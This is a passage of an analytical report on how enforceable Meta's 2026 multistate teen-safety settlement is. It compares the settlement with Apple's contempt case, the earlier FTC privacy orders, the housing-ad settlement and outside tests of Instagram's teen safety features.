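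This standard makes some terms much easier to enforce than others. "Midnight" and a reply to 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours each have only one meaning, but Meta could argue for a long time about whether it had decided an adult's appeal in a "timely manner" or deleted a selfie within a "reasonable period".

Gonzalez Rogers has already dealt with a large technology company that she thought was evading an order. In 2021 she told Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment options outside its App Store. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on the purchases. Epic Games, which had brought the case, complained in March. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt, found that one of its executives had lied under oath, and referred the matter to federal prosecutors. She also criticised Apple for claiming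 privilege over documents that did not qualify. An appeals court later upheld the contempt finding but objected to part of her remedy.

That case should discourage Meta from the "minimal or literal" compliance described in the document the states showed at trial. But Apple charged the commission for more than a year before the judge stopped it. Meta's agreement runs until 2036, and another judge may be supervising it by then.

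Any fine would have to be very large to matter. Meta took in about $700 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine of $1 million a day would be about 0.14% of its revenue. A judge can keep raising the fine until the company complies.

### The ban on false safety claims

The judgment also forbids Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Consumer protection law already forbids such statements, but according to Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026), the attorneys general can now enforce the judgment's ban directly, without proving a separate violation of that law.

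This arrangement could save the states years. They needed a lawsuit and a trial to reveal how few teenagers used the "Take a Break" reminder that Meta had publicly promoted. If Meta made a similarly misleading claim about the night block in 2028, the auditor could check it against the company's records and tell the committee. The states could then go straight to the court that entered the judgment.

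However, the states can enforce this ban only if a majority of the State Committee agrees. On a committee of six, that means four votes, so three offices could block enforcement. The attorneys general have cooperated across party lines since 2021, but elections will change the committee's members, and some future members may be friendlier to Meta. A release normally covers past conduct, so a state that lost the vote could probably still sue over a new statement under its own consumer protection law, but it would face the slow process that the ban was supposed to replace.

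The full audit reports are confidential, so outsiders can check Meta's claims only against the public summary. A journalist who doubted a claim would have to trust the committee to notice any contradiction.

### Meta's record under earlier orders

Meta has had outside assessors before, and the first did little good. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Facebook settled charges that the company had misled users about their privacy. The 20-year order banned false statements about privacy and required an outside firm to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years.

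Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a warning from its main privacy settings page, according to a complaint the FTC filed in 2019. The warning had told users that apps their friends used could also get their data, which Facebook continued to share.

The accounting firm PwC, which carried out the assessments, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. Yet Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. The FTC announced an investigation only after newspapers exposed the affair in March 2018.

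The case ended with a $5 billion penalty and a new order, but few consequences for the people in charge. Shareholders sued Meta's leaders, accusing the board of ignoring the 2012 agreement, and the two sides settled on the second day of the trial, according to LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*. The shareholders had sought $8 billion for the company. Al Bayan's *زوكربيرغ تحت الضغط.. 190 مليون دولار لتفادي المحاكمة التاريخية* reports that they settled for $190 million, which came from the directors' liability insurance. About 30% of that was set to go to the lawyers. The board also agreed to change its policies on insider trading and whistleblower protection. The whistleblower changes could help the states, which may depend on employees to tell them what an auditor has missed.

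The FTC's second order, which a court approved in 2020, was meant to fix the weak assessments. The FTC approves the assessor and can remove it, and the assessor must gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on what managers tell it. Mark Zuckerberg must also certify every quarter that the company is complying.

In May 2023 the FTC cited gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found in Meta's privacy programme, and accused the company of violating the order. It also alleged that Meta had misled parents about Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children, because flaws in the app had let some children communicate with people their parents had not approved. The FTC proposed barring Meta from profiting from minors' data. Meta called this "a political stunt" and sued to block the proceeding.

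The states' auditor looks more like the second assessor than the first, because it can examine Meta's systems itself. But the second order shows that a good assessment doesn't lead to quick enforcement. The states have one advantage over the FTC, whose priorities change with each president. If some attorneys general lose interest, others can still press the committee to act or, in an emergency, go to court alone.

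Meta did better under a narrower order. In 2022 it settled a Justice Department lawsuit alleging that its advertising system discriminated in who saw housing ads. Meta agreed to build a system to make the people who saw each ad more closely match the mix of people the advertiser had targeted. By the end of 2023, the two groups could differ by no more than 10% in sex for 91.7% of the ads, and by no more than 10% in race or ethnicity for 81%. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked the results against Meta's data and reported that the company had met its targets.

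The housing order had numerical targets, a reviewer with the data to check them, and a court that could act if Meta failed. The teen settlement's time limits and age checks have all three for the first five years. The settlement's promises on harmful content and suspicious adults are closer to the 2012 order's general duty to protect privacy, and Meta is more likely to fall short on them without anyone being able to prove it.

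### How Instagram's earlier safety tools performed

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and the states' first witness, had already tested whether Instagram's safety tools worked as Meta described. He did so with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, and several child-safety organisations. They published the results in September 2025 as *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*.

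The researchers listed 53 safety features that Meta had announced for young users and were able to test 47. They set up accounts posing as teenagers and adults, then tried to do what each feature was supposed to prevent. Their ratings were:

| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer available or ineffective | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm but had limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |

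Some of the failures were basic. Reuters repeated a few of the tests and found that someone using a teenager's account could get around a block on searches linked to eating disorders by leaving out the space between two words.

Meta replied that the report misrepresented its work and how its tools function. It said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. It also said it had merged some of the features rated as unavailable into others. That is a fair objection to the 64% figure, which doesn't separate tools that Meta had replaced from tools that didn't work. Béjar and the campaign groups are also long-standing critics of the company. But Meta's averages don't explain why users could get around a search block by leaving out a space.

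EPIC also argues that Teen Accounts and the existing parental controls have fallen short. But the tests give some reason to expect the settlement's main limits to work better. The features that worked included muting notifications at night and requiring a parent's approval to change a teenager's settings. Both follow a simple rule, while many of the features that failed depended on interpreting a post, a search or a stranger's message. The night block and the daily limit also follow simple rules, so they should work reliably on any account that Meta has correctly identified as a teenager's.

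The states' auditor could use the same method and, unlike outside researchers, could also see Meta's records afterwards. Test accounts can show that a feature fails, but not how many teenagers are affected. Outside researchers can also keep testing and send what they find to an attorney general, although Meta might shut down their accounts.

### The research foundation

IAPP and Scientific American report that the settlement will set up the research foundation, but the main text of the agreement does not appear to contain this promise. It may be in an exhibit or a separate document. The states can ask a court to enforce the promise if it is part of the judgment, but if it is only a public commitment, Meta could delay the foundation or give it very little data, and the states might have no remedy.

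Meta's past work with researchers is a reason to want the terms in writing. In 2021, after an Italian researcher noticed that data Meta had given to academics studying misinformation didn't match a report it had published, the company admitted that the large dataset left out about half of its American users. The researchers couldn't inspect the original records, so they had to rely on Meta to explain and correct the error.

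The same year, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy, the group that later tested the teen safety tools with Béjar. The researchers had been studying political advertising with data from volunteers who had installed a browser extension. Facebook said it had acted to protect privacy in line with the FTC's order. An FTC official wrote to Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate, because the order did not bar exceptions for research in the public interest. Meta could make a similar argument about teenagers' data, and it would be a stronger one because minors' privacy calls for more caution.

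Meta kept a lot of control even in a project that went well. For the studies of the 2020 election, including the one on chronological feeds, it let outside academics decide what to publish. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor whom the project appointed to observe the work, considered the research trustworthy. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and to process it. To avoid the same dependence, the new foundation would need its own technical staff and a fixed list of data that Meta has to provide.
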